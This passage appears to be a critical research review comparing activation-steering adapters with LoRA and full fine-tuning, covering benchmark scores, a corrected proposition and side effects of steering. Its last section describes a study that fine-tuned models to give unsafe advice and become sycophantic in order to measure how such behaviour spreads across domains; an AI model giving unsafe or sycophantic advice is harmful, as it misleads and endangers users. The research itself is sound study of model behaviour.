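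For each model, method and task, they tried five learning rates, chose the best on validation data, and averaged the accuracy of five training runs, except for full fine-tuning, which had only one run. Training went through the data once, or three times for GSM8K. The learning rate rose gradually at the start and fell later for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and stayed constant for ReFT and the post-block adapters.

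The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Method | Parameters trained | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.26–0.45% | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| ReFT, rank 8 | 0.02–0.04% | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 | −2.8 |
| Post-block, rank 8 | 0.02–0.04% | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 | about +0.5 |
| Post-block, rank 1 | 0.003–0.005% | −2.8 | −1.5 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
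| Post-block, one vector | 0.001–0.003% | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 | −1.7 |
| LoFiT | 0.001–0.003% | −7.3 | −4.5 | −2.3 | −9.2 |
| JoLA | 0.003–0.007% | −5.9 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −8.9 |

The rank-8 post-block figure for Llama 3.1 8B covers five tasks and leaves out ARC-Challenge. On those five tasks, LoRA averages +0.2 and ReFT −2.7. A few of the paper's reported differences don't match its own scores. Recalculating them from the scores changes LoFiT's average on Llama 3.2 1B to −6.3 and the other averages by at most about 0.3.

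### How much the small gap means

An average difference can be close to zero because gains and losses cancel. On Llama 3.2 1B, the post-block adapter was 2.0 points below full fine-tuning on BoolQ and 1.9 above it on Winogrande. Ignoring signs, the typical difference on a single task is about 1 point in each of the three smaller models. The largest difference in those models is 3.1 points, on ListOps in Qwen. These differences are still small, but larger than the average.

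Full fine-tuning was run only once, so how much its scores would change with another random seed is unknown. If each score varied by 1 point between runs, the average over six tasks would vary by about 0.4 points, twice the gap on Llama 3.2 1B. Some test sets are also small. AQuA has 254 test questions, so the adapter's 0.3-point lead there is less than one question.

The benchmark tables also leave out the untrained models' scores, so we can't calculate what share of the improvement an adapter recovers. If full fine-tuning reached 90% and an adapter reached 89%, the adapter would have recovered nearly all of the gain for a model that started at 30%, but only half for one that started at 88%. On GSM8K in Qwen, full fine-tuning scored 37.0%, and all seven alternatives in the table scored higher, including the fixed vectors. We can't use such a task to judge which method comes closest to reproducing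 what fine-tuning learned.

Winogrande has a similar problem in the smallest models. Each question has two candidates, so guessing on the 1,770 test questions would usually score between 47.7% and 52.3%. Every method on Gemma, including full fine-tuning, fell within that range. The post-block adapter's 0.6-point gap on this task is therefore a difference between two models that show no clear sign of having learned it. ReFT scored 49.2% with a standard deviation of zero over five runs, as it would if the model gave the same answer to every question.

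On Llama 3.2 1B, full fine-tuning scored 58.2% on Winogrande. The scores for post-block edits did not consistently rise or fall with the size of the edit. A fixed vector scored 57.6%, a rank-1 adapter 52.0%, a rank-8 adapter 60.1%, and a rank-64 adapter, from a separate experiment in the same paper, 52.4%. A larger adapter can express everything a smaller one can, so the differences among the adapters must come from training. The rank-8 adapter's 1.9-point lead over full fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about expressiveness.

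### LoRA is a closer competitor than the averages suggest

On Qwen, LoRA scored higher than post-block steering on all six tasks, and by 4 points on both Winogrande and ListOps, although Adila and colleagues say in their abstract that post-block steering consistently outperforms LoRA. Full fine-tuning's average was below LoRA's but above that of post-block steering.

In Gemma, the post-block adapter's advantage over LoRA comes from ListOps, where LoRA scored 53.6% with a standard deviation of 9.3 points, so its result depended heavily on the run. On the other five tasks, LoRA averaged 0.4 points above full fine-tuning and the post-block adapter averaged 0.7 points below it. LoRA's instability is a disadvantage for an engineer who can do only one run, but it is weak evidence about which updates either method can express.

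On Llama 3.2 1B, the post-block adapter beat LoRA on more tasks, but here LoRA's rank mattered. Doubling the rank to 16 raised LoRA's score from 84.7% to 88.4% on BoolQ and from 57.0% to 64.3% on Winogrande, both above the rank-8 post-block scores, but didn't help on GSM8K. Full fine-tuning reached 58.2% on Winogrande, less than rank-16 LoRA, so it isn't an upper limit on what this model can learn, and matching its score doesn't require matching its weight update.

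The strongest argument for the post-block adapter is its small size, which matters when storing adapters for thousands of tasks. It came close to LoRA on most tasks and did better on several, with about a tenth of the parameters. But LoRA and full fine-tuning also change attention. Adila and Cooper say that LoRA adapted every linear layer in their earlier experiments. The benchmark therefore compares ways of adapting the whole model, and close scores don't show that an edit has reproduced an MLP weight update.

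### Fixed vectors at two points

LoFiT (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) edits the outputs of attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention sublayer. JoLA (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) learns both the edits and where to make them, so a comparison with JoLA can't isolate the effect of one location.

LoFiT makes a better comparison. Adila and colleagues applied it to every head, with the same parameter budget as one vector per block. That budget fits a fixed vector for each head. In a Llama block, attention joins the heads' outputs into one long vector and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_o$. If $v$ contains the fixed vectors for all the heads, LoFiT changes attention's output by

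$$W_o(a + v) - W_o a = W_o v,$$

where $a$ is the joined output before the edit. The change is the same for every token that LoFiT edits, so LoFiT amounts to adding a fixed vector to attention's output. This is the attention-output form of a pre-MLP edit. The post-block version adds its fixed vector after the MLP.

The post-block vector did better than LoFiT in both Llama models, about the same in Gemma, and about 1 point worse in Qwen. LoFiT's average in Qwen was also slightly higher than the rank-1 post-block adapter's, although Adila and colleagues say that their method has the best average on every model in this group.

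Much of the difference in Llama 3.1 8B comes from Winogrande, where LoFiT scored 48.7% and JoLA 50.3%, no better than guessing, while the post-block vector scored 86.6%. Without Winogrande, LoFiT is 3.2 points below full fine-tuning and the post-block vector is 1.7 points below. LoFiT reached 77.8% on Winogrande in the smaller Qwen model, so its failure in Llama seems at least as likely to come from a training problem as from a limit on what a vector at attention's output can do. The appendix doesn't list separate learning rates for LoFiT or JoLA, which would help settle this.

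The appendix also seems to contain a copying error. On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviations for LoFiT and JoLA are identical to those for LoRA and ReFT on all four tasks it covers. Another table gives the same values for LoRA, so the LoFiT and JoLA values are probably the wrong ones. We therefore don't know how consistent LoFiT and JoLA were on that model.

The comparison with LoFiT tests whether a constant edit works better before the MLP or after it. Even if the other method clearly outperforms LoFiT, that would not show that an adapter should take the vector after the skip connection as input, because a constant edit does not depend on any input. The contrast is also weakened because both methods edit every block, so from the second block onwards, each MLP receives the effects of earlier edits in both cases.

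### Why ReFT falls behind

ReFT is the most important baseline for the argument about location. In their blog post, Adila and Cooper attribute the improvement over ReFT simply to moving the adapter past the skip connection, and they call the comparison between ReFT and their linear adapter the fairest. But if the baseline edited the block's output, where ReFT normally acts, the location can't explain the difference in scores.

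A comparison with the fixed vectors suggests the same conclusion, and it doesn't depend on where exactly the ReFT baseline acted. Setting $W = R$ in ReFT's formula cancels the terms that depend on its input and leaves

$$\delta h = R^\top b,$$

which can be any fixed vector. In Llama and Qwen, such a vector has the same effect before and after the skip connection. ReFT can therefore make every edit that the one-vector post-block method can make, at least on the tokens that ReFT edits. Yet ReFT had the lower average in all four models, despite having about sixteen times as many parameters. (In Gemma, the argument also requires that ReFT edit the stream after the extra normalisation.)

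The post-block point's greater expressiveness can't account for this, because a fixed vector doesn't use it. The choice of which tokens to edit may explain much of it. According to the appendix, Adila and colleagues tuned ReFT by trying two settings, one that edits only the last token of the prompt and one that edits its first seven and last seven tokens. They describe no such restriction for their own adapters, whose formula applies to any hidden state.

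We would expect this restriction to hurt performance most on ListOps. The expressions are long, so the edits leave most of their tokens untouched, and the model has to work out nested parts before it can combine them. In Llama 3.2 1B, ReFT scored 49.3% on ListOps, compared with 64.6% for one post-block vector per block and 64.1% for LoFiT. The paper links ReFT's weakness to the importance of attention in ListOps. But LoFiT scored about 15 points higher than ReFT, even though LoFiT's vectors come before the MLP and don't depend on the token.

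ReFT's orthonormality constraint may also have made it harder to train. In Gemma, ReFT scored 27.8% on ARC-Challenge, while every other method in the table scored at least 44%. Since ReFT could have learned a fixed vector, this low score may mean that training went badly.

Adila and colleagues applied ReFT at every layer in this benchmark, so the number of layers doesn't explain the difference. In their limitations section, they say more generally that their gains combine the post-block location with editing all layers, and that their results don't fully separate the effect of where to intervene from that of how. The comparison with ReFT also doesn't separate the effects of the differences in token positions and constraints.

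### Instruction tuning

Adila and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 instructions paired with answers. They then evaluated it with AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score is the percentage of 805 instructions on which the model's answer beats GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for answer length.

| Method | Parameters trained | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 11.49 | 0.51 |
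| Post-block, nonlinear, rank 16 | 0.05% | 11.34 | 0.48 |
| Post-block, linear, rank 16 | 0.05% | 11.00 | 0.53 |
| ReFT, rank 16, all layers | 0.05% | 10.96 | 0.43 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.26% | 10.52 | 0.48 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.52% | 9.59 | 0.40 |
| ReFT, rank 4, four layers | 0.004% | 9.50 | 0.49 |

The top five results are too close to rank. The difference between the nonlinear adapter and rank-8 LoRA is 0.82, with a standard error of about 0.68 if we treat the errors as independent. Only the bottom two methods are clearly below full fine-tuning. All the models answered the same instructions, so comparing their results on each instruction could detect smaller differences, but the paper reports only the totals.

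ReFT and the linear post-block adapter differ by only 0.04 points here, where both have the same rank and number of parameters and edit every layer. In the benchmark, ReFT was about 3.3 points behind the linear post-block adapter in the same model, on the five tasks that allow a comparison. If one location were generally better, its advantage should have appeared in both experiments. Increasing ReFT from rank 4 at four layers to rank 16 at every layer raised its score by about 1.5 points, so the rank and the number of layers edited seem to matter more on this task than any difference between ReFT and the linear post-block adapter.

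Full fine-tuning and LoRA each used the better of two learning rates, while the post-block adapters used one fixed rate. This should favour the baselines slightly, although only two rates were tried. LoRA got worse when its rank doubled, which suggests at least one of its settings was poor. The table doesn't include the untrained model, so we can't tell how much of the 11% came from training.

### Reinforcement learning

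For the reinforcement-learning experiment, Adila and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason from a larger model's outputs, on GSM8K. They used GRPO, a method in which the model writes several solutions to a problem and is trained to make those that score above the group's average more likely. They tried 12 learning rates and averaged three runs.

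Accuracy rose from 10.2% to 84.7% with nonlinear post-block adapters and to 84.3% with linear ones. LoRA reached 81.5% with 13 times as many parameters. The reported uncertainties are between 0.5 and 0.8 points, so the post-block adapters' lead of about 3 points over LoRA is more convincing than any of the differences in instruction tuning.

This experiment didn't include a full fine-tuning run, so it can't show how close the edits came to one. It also didn't test an adapter at another location. The starting score may have been low partly because the researchers limited answers to 1,025 tokens, which a model that writes long chains of reasoning could easily exceed. Some of the gain may come from learning to finish in time or to present the answer correctly, and both may need a much simpler change than improving at mathematics.

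Sinii and colleagues did include full fine-tuning in their reinforcement-learning experiments, and their fixed vectors came within 1.5 points of it on average. Together, the two studies are good evidence that small edits to the residual stream can produce most of the gains from reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Neither study tested whether the edited model solves the same problems in the same way as a fully fine-tuned one.

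### Other comparisons of edit locations

No independent group seems to have repeated the benchmark yet. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) also compares locations, but its goal is to make a model's outputs more varied. It tests a Gemma model on writing software tests, comparing edits made just before attention's output matrix with edits at a second location. The paper describes that second location as the MLP's output in its text but as the residual stream in its results.

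Edits at the later point worked well at moderate strength and improved how often the generated code ran correctly. Edits in attention could be stronger without ruining the output and gave better test coverage, so the paper uses them by default. It suggests they work better because later layers can adapt to an early edit. That adaptation would be useful for producing variety, but would make it harder to reproduce a particular hidden state.

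*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) questions whether choosing a location is enough. Most steering methods edit the whole vector at the output of attention, the MLP or the block, but the paper argues that this vector mixes quite different components. Its method, AUSteer, selects individual units and adapts the strength of the edit to the input. The paper reports that AUSteer outperforms other steering methods while changing less of the vector. This comparison between steering methods doesn't show which location best imitates a weight update, but it suggests that the choice of method at one location can matter as much as the choice of location.

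### The missing control

None of these experiments tests the same adapter at all three points with everything else held fixed. The oracle tests in *pre MLP steering* come closest, but the oracle's content changes with its location, and the tests include neither a trained adapter nor a post-block edit.

A proper test would begin by fine-tuning only $W_g$, $W_u$ and $W_d$, with attention and normalisation frozen, so that the target is purely an MLP update. The same kind of adapter, with the same rank, would then go in at each intervention point, in the same layers and on every token. The learning rate would have to be tuned separately for each point, because an edit before the MLP may need a different scale from one after it.

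| Adapter | Reads | Adds its result to |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-MLP, branch-only | MLP input $h$ | MLP input |
| Post-MLP | MLP output $y$ | MLP output |
| Post-block | block output $z$ | block output |
| Parallel | MLP input $h$ | MLP output |

Comparing the parallel adapter with the post-MLP adapter separates the effect of what an adapter reads from the effect of where it writes. If the parallel adapter did much better, the cause would be information that is missing from $y$, or present there in a form that a small adapter can't use.

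It would be best to start by training the adapters in one block to copy that block's fine-tuned output, because the block's input is then identical in both models and no other adapter can compensate for an error. Researchers could compare the squared error on new text with the size of the change that fine-tuning made. Training adapters in every block on the task itself would then show whether differences in a single block still matter once the adapters can work together.

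Accuracy alone would not be enough in that round, because two models can have the same score but give different answers. With Qwen's BoolQ scores of 91.4% and 90.7%, the two models must agree on at least 82% of the questions, but this is weak evidence of a match because the same minimum applies to any two models with those scores. The test should therefore also record how often the models give the same answer and the KL divergence between their predictions. Fine-tuning the model several times from different random starts would show how much agreement to expect, because an adapter trained only on the task can't be expected to agree with one fine-tuned model much better than another fine-tuned model does.

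A fixed vector would be a useful check on the setup. In Llama, adding it before the skip connection is the same operation as adding it after, so with the same random start and learning rate, the two versions should give the same result apart from rounding. If their scores differed by several points, the cause would have to be something other than where the vector was added.

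## What can weight updates do that activation edits cannot?

A linear post-block adapter has to apply the same linear map to the skip term and the MLP's output, whereas updating the MLP's last matrix changes only the MLP's output. Adila and colleagues conclude from this that weight updates and activation edits can express different functions, and that training both together can express more functions than training either alone.

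### Separating the skip term from the MLP

Write $x$ for the skip term, $F(x)$ for the MLP's hidden vector and $W_2$ for its output matrix, so that the block returns $x + W_2F(x)$. Proposition 4.1 in the paper keeps $F$ fixed. It adds an update $\delta W$ to the output matrix and a linear post-block adapter with matrix $K$ (the paper calls it $\delta h$):

$$\hat g(x) = (I + K)\big(x + (W_2 + \delta W)F(x)\big).$$

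Multiplying this out shows what each kind of training can change.

| What is trained | Matrix applied to $x$ | Matrix applied to $F(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $I$ | $W_2$ |
| Output matrix | $I$ | $W_2 + \delta W$ |
| Linear post-block adapter | $I + K$ | $(I + K)W_2$ |
| Both | $I + K$ | $(I + K)(W_2 + \delta W)$ |

Training the output matrix leaves $x$ as it is. The adapter changes both terms, but always by the same factor. With both, we can aim for any function $Ax + BF(x)$ in which $A$ is invertible. The first matrix requires $I + K = A$, the second requires $A(W_2 + \delta W) = B$, and so

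$$\delta W = A^{-1}B - W_2.$$

The paper's appendix mistakenly has $(A - I)^{-1}B - W_2$ instead. That formula fails even for $A = I$, where ordinary fine-tuning is enough without an adapter, because $A - I$ is then zero and has no inverse. The proposition still holds after the correction, since almost every square matrix is invertible. The exceptions are targets that delete part of the skip term. With $A = 0$, for instance, the adapter would also delete the MLP's output.

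Adila and colleagues illustrate the proposition in two dimensions. Both $x$ and $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lie along the first axis, and the base model returns $(x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x),\, 0)$. The options are then:

- Training the output weights gives $(x + \alpha_1\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \alpha_2\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$.
- A linear post-block adapter gives $(\beta_1(x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)),\ \beta_2(x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)))$.
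- Training both can give $(\gamma_1x + \gamma_2\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ 0)$ with separate coefficients.

Taking $\gamma_1 = -1$ and $\gamma_2 = 2$ makes the first coordinate equal to $|x|$, a function that neither method can produce alone.

| First coordinate | $x = 1$ | $x = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | −1 |
| Target, $\lvert x\rvert$ | 1 | 1 |
| Output weights only | $1 + \alpha_1$ | −1 |
| Linear adapter only | $2\beta_1$ | $-\beta_1$ |
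| Both | 1 | 1 |

Changing the ReLU's output weight can't affect the output at $x = -1$, because the ReLU is zero there. The adapter alone always gives outputs of opposite signs at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. Using both changes together can produce the target, $|x|$. The ReLU's weight goes from 1 to $-2$, and the adapter multiplies the sum of $x$ and the weighted ReLU by $-1$, which gives $-(x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)) = |x|$. The appendix's formula would change the weight to $-1$ instead, and the output at $x = 1$ would be 0 rather than 1.

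### Fixed features and linear adapters

Neither limit holds without the proposition's assumptions. Fine-tuning normally trains the MLP's input weights as well, and so changes $F$. In the example, changing the ReLU's input weight from 1 to $-1$ and its output weight from 1 to 2 gives

$$x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$$

for every input, with no adapter at all. A nonlinear adapter can also do the job alone. The block's output $z = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ still determines $x$, and adding

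$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

turns $z$ into $|x|$ with two hidden units. Adila and colleagues acknowledge the first of these escapes, since they restrict the claim to features that can't represent the identity function. They also note that when $x$ and $F(x)$ lie in different subspaces a linear adapter could separate them, though only with very large coefficients.

The limit on steering also depends on the adapter's input. A linear adapter that received $x$ and $F(x)$ separately could add $(A - I)x + (B - W_2)F(x)$, which covers every choice of $A$ and $B$, including the ones that joint training misses. So the proposition separates a module that takes the hidden vector as input from one that takes only the block's output, rather than weights from activations in general.

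One limit on MLP updates remains in a real block, even if fine-tuning changes every weight in the MLP. A post-block adapter can halve the block's output vector whatever its length, but the MLP can't subtract half of the skip term, because normalisation removes the skip term's length from the MLP's input. Full fine-tuning could partly make up for this in later blocks, because it trains every later matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. Apart from normalisation, multiplying the stream by an invertible matrix is equivalent to adjusting all of those matrices instead.

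### Why the two learn the same directions

Adila and colleagues report that training a LoRA update and a post-block adapter together barely improves on either alone, even though the two methods may be complementary. They trace the problem to the first steps of training.

Put the tokens' hidden vectors in the columns of a matrix $F$, their skip terms in $X$, the block outputs $X + W_2F$ in $Z$, and the differences between target and actual outputs in $R$. (The paper writes $Y$ for $Z$, so its two gradients are $RY^\top$ and $RF^\top$.) With squared error as the loss, and both updates still close to zero, gradient descent moves them in the directions

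$$K \propto RZ^\top, \qquad \delta W \propto RF^\top.$$

Both products begin with $R$, so both updates write along combinations of the same errors. Substituting for $Z$ makes the overlap more explicit:

$$RZ^\top = RX^\top + (RF^\top)W_2^\top.$$

The second term can write only in directions that $RF^\top$ also writes in. The first term could still dominate and point elsewhere, and Adila and colleagues say that the overlap isn't guaranteed. They therefore measured it on Winogrande, at three layers of a Llama model, by comparing the 50 strongest output directions of the two products. The directions matched nearly one to one. (The figure's caption calls these right singular vectors, but they must be the left ones, as the text has it, because the right ones have different lengths.)

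Their remedy is a constraint on where the adapter can write. Let the columns of $V$ be an orthonormal basis for LoRA's output directions, and let $U$ be the adapter's output matrix. They replace $U$ with

$$(I - VV^\top)U,$$

which removes everything the adapter would write along those directions. With rank-8 LoRA and a stream of 2,048 numbers, the adapter loses only eight directions.

On 100 Winogrande prompts in Llama-3.2-1B, the two shifts were strongly correlated without the constraint and had a cosine similarity close to zero with it. The second result is almost guaranteed, because the projection makes the adapter's edit perpendicular to whatever LoRA writes through its output matrix. It confirms that the constraint works as designed, but not that the two parts have learned useful, different things. The adapter's output matrices still had norms between 0.8 and 1.4, so it hadn't simply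 switched off.

This constraint is in tension with the proposition that motivates it. Two updates can write in the same direction without being redundant, because the adapter's strength depends on $z$ and LoRA's on $F(x)$. The solution for $|x|$ needs both to write along the first axis, which the constraint forbids. Using the second dimension doesn't help, because although LoRA could write the ReLU's value there for the adapter to copy back, the adapter couldn't then erase it, and the second coordinate would no longer be zero. If the constraint improves training, it more likely does so by stopping two low-rank updates from competing for the same few directions than by allowing the separation in Proposition 4.1.

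### What joint training gained

The experiment combined rank-8 LoRA with a rank-64 post-block adapter, which together train 0.79% of the parameters. The fairest single-method comparison is rank-16 LoRA, which trains 0.90%. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations for BoolQ and Winogrande where available.

| Model and task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 16 | Adapter | Joint | Joint, constrained |
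|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, BoolQ | 88.2 | 84.7 ± 0.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 ± 0.5 | 88.4 ± 0.8 | 88.5 ± 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Winogrande | 58.2 | 57.0 ± 4.9 | 64.3 | 52.4 ± 0.4 | 56.9 ± 3.0 | 59.3 ± 4.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 32.2 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BoolQ | 83.3 | 84.7 ± 0.6 | 84.8 | 81.4 ± 0.7 | 84.5 ± 0.9 | 84.8 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Winogrande | 51.4 | 51.4 ± 3.3 | 51.8 | 50.8 ± 0.6 | 51.3 ± 0.9 | 50.9 ± 1.3 |
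| Gemma 3 1B, GSM8K | 23.4 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, BoolQ | 91.4 | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 91.0 | 90.3 ± 0.3 | 90.7 ± 1.0 | 91.4 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, Winogrande | 83.0 | 84.6 ± 0.8 | 83.0 | 82.5 ± 0.7 | 82.7 ± 0.6 | 83.5 ± 1.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 37.0 | 37.6 | 38.3 | 37.3 | 37.9 | 38.8 |

Adila and colleagues say that joint training surpasses the limits of either method alone "by up to 3.8%". They don't say which result this refers to, but only one comparison with a single method gives that number. On BoolQ with Llama 3.2 1B, constrained joint training scored 88.5% and rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. The adapter alone scored 86.2%, so joint training beat the better of the two methods by 2.3 points. Rank-16 LoRA scored 88.4%, as did joint training without the constraint. A larger LoRA therefore achieves nearly all of the 3.8-point gain without an adapter or constraint.

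Across all nine rows, constrained joint training beat rank-16 LoRA five times, tied once and lost three times. Its largest win was 0.6 points. Its largest loss was 5.0 points, on Winogrande in Llama, where results varied a lot between runs. Without that row, its average lead is about 0.1 points. This is a respectable result for a method with slightly fewer parameters, but it doesn't show that combining weight and activation updates overcomes a performance limit.

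The evidence that the constraint itself helps is better. Adding the constraint raised the score in seven of the nine rows and lowered it in one, with an average gain of 0.7 points. Many of the gains are within the variation between runs, but most of the changes were increases. Unconstrained joint training beat both of its components in only three rows.

Adila and colleagues suggest that weights and activations may serve different functions in GSM8K and BoolQ, such as retrieving knowledge and following a procedure, while Winogrande needs only one of these functions. None of their experiments tests this, and the explanation doesn't fit well with GSM8K in Llama, where constrained joint training did slightly worse than either component alone.

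### Preference and utility

Even if two methods do equally well on the task they were trained for, they may differ in what else they change. Xu and colleagues, whose formula treats both methods as changes to a linear layer, measured the intended and unintended effects separately. For each prompt they took two prepared answers, $A_+$, which shows the target concept, and $A_-$, which shows its opposite. They defined

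$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_+)}{P(A_-)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P(A_+) + P(A_-)}{1 - P(A_+) - P(A_-)}.$$

Suppose steering changes the probabilities of the positive and negative answers from 6% and 2% to 3% and 0.1%. Preference rises from 1.1 to 3.4, because the positive answer is now 30 times as likely as the negative one. Utility falls from −2.4 to −3.4, because both answers are now less likely. Utility can be too harsh a measure, since it also falls if the steered model switches to a different good answer.

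Their design is unusually close to the comparison we want. They trained either the MLP's down projection or a LoRA update to it, and compared these with a vector added to the residual stream, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. As they increased the strength of each intervention, preference rose linearly at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. The curves had much the same shape for all three methods.

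Xu and colleagues explain this with an "activation manifold", a region where hidden states normally lie. Moving a state towards a concept raises preference, but moving it out of the region makes the later layers process it less reliably. Curves based on this idea fit most of the measurements with $R^2$ above 0.95, but the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, so a good fit supports the explanation only modestly.

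The table gives the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency of the text the models wrote, on ten concepts from the AxBench benchmark. The maximum is 2, and the unmodified models score about 0.5. Ordinary training teaches the model to imitate the example answers, RePS trains on preferences between paired answers, and SPLIT, the paper's own method, trains on both answers while widening the gap between them.

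| Model and training method | Down projection | LoRA | Fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ordinary training | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| Gemma, RePS | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| Gemma, SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| Qwen, ordinary training | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| Qwen, RePS | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Qwen, SPLIT | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

The vector did best in Qwen with every training method, and the training method often mattered more than the form of the intervention. A vector computed without training, from the difference between average activations, scored only about 1.0 in both models. The test used eight prompts for each of ten concepts, so small differences in the table mean little. Expressing a concept may also be close to a constant change in behaviour, which would favour a fixed vector over weight updates. Xu and colleagues say they left complex multi-turn reasoning largely unexplored.

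In another test, they fitted the strength curves on the training examples and used them to predict preference on new examples. On AxBench, the predictions for trained vectors had $R^2$ values between 0.65 and 0.74. The values ranged from −0.56 to 0.74 for LoRA, and from −12.0 to −1.2 for updates to the whole down projection. A negative value means that the curve predicted worse than a constant would have. So it was easier to predict how a vector's effect would vary with its strength. A weight update that had partly memorised its 64 training examples per concept would produce this pattern, but more predictable effects don't necessarily mean that the behaviour itself generalises better.

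### Side effects

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering allows local and reversible changes, whereas full fine-tuning is prone to forgetting and unintended drift. Reversibility is an advantage over full fine-tuning but not over LoRA, which an engineer can also remove. Recent measurements suggest that steering's effects often aren't local.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so steering behaviour A could strengthen B while steering B weakened A. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. Similarity is symmetric, so it cannot explain the asymmetry, and something in the later layers must respond to the two edits differently.

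In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using up to 500 concepts and 15 measures. They included LoRA and full fine-tuning, but trained full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts to save computing time. Stronger steering effects on the target generally came with larger side effects. No activation method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall. In the 9-billion-parameter model, a learned method that adapts its strength to each token improved the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures.

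They also trained on English and tested on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. The intended effect often carried over, but the side effects grew, mainly because answers became less relevant and less fluent. The target behaviour alone is therefore not enough to judge generalisation. These results don't favour weight updates, however, because the baseline that steering failed to beat was a prompt.

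### Generalisation outside the training domain

A more direct sign of a difference comes from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice in others, such as DIY. For each pair of domains, the two rates $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ followed roughly a straight line,

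$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The slope $\beta$ shows how readily the behaviour spreads. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or LoRA's rank hardly affected it.

The slope for unsafe advice depended on which layers were trained. For medicine and DIY, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. If the unsafe rate in medicine rose from 50% to 84%, which is one standard deviation, a rate of 16% in DIY would rise to about 36% with the first slope and 26% with the second. Training the last layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice, but the choice of layers made little difference for a second trait, sycophancy.

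Mukherjee and colleagues then tried steering in one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At each layer, they took a model already fine-tuned to be unsafe, subtracted its average activations on safe medical answers from those on unsafe ones, and added the difference to the original model at various strengths. Unlike fine-tuning, whose effect fell with depth, steering produced the most unsafe answers at a middle layer and often very few at early or late ones. Training the last three layers could still teach the behaviour strongly in the training domain, an effect that fixed vectors did not match at that depth.

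The steering vector does not represent activation edits well. It was computed from averages rather than trained, it couldn't adapt to each token, and it acted at one layer, whereas fine-tuning changed three. In some cases steering also produced few unsafe answers, which left little variation for estimating a slope. A trained post-block adapter might behave much more like the weight updates.

Their method would make that easy to test. Researchers could train a LoRA update to the down projection and a post-block adapter in the same three layers, on the same unsafe medical advice, and plot both on the same axes. Each method would need several training runs of different lengths, so that the two could be compared at equal in-domain rates. If the points fell on one line, the adapter would have reproduced how the behaviour spreads as well as the behaviour itself. Two separate lines would mean that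 the behaviour spreads differently under the two methods even when they score equally on the training task.
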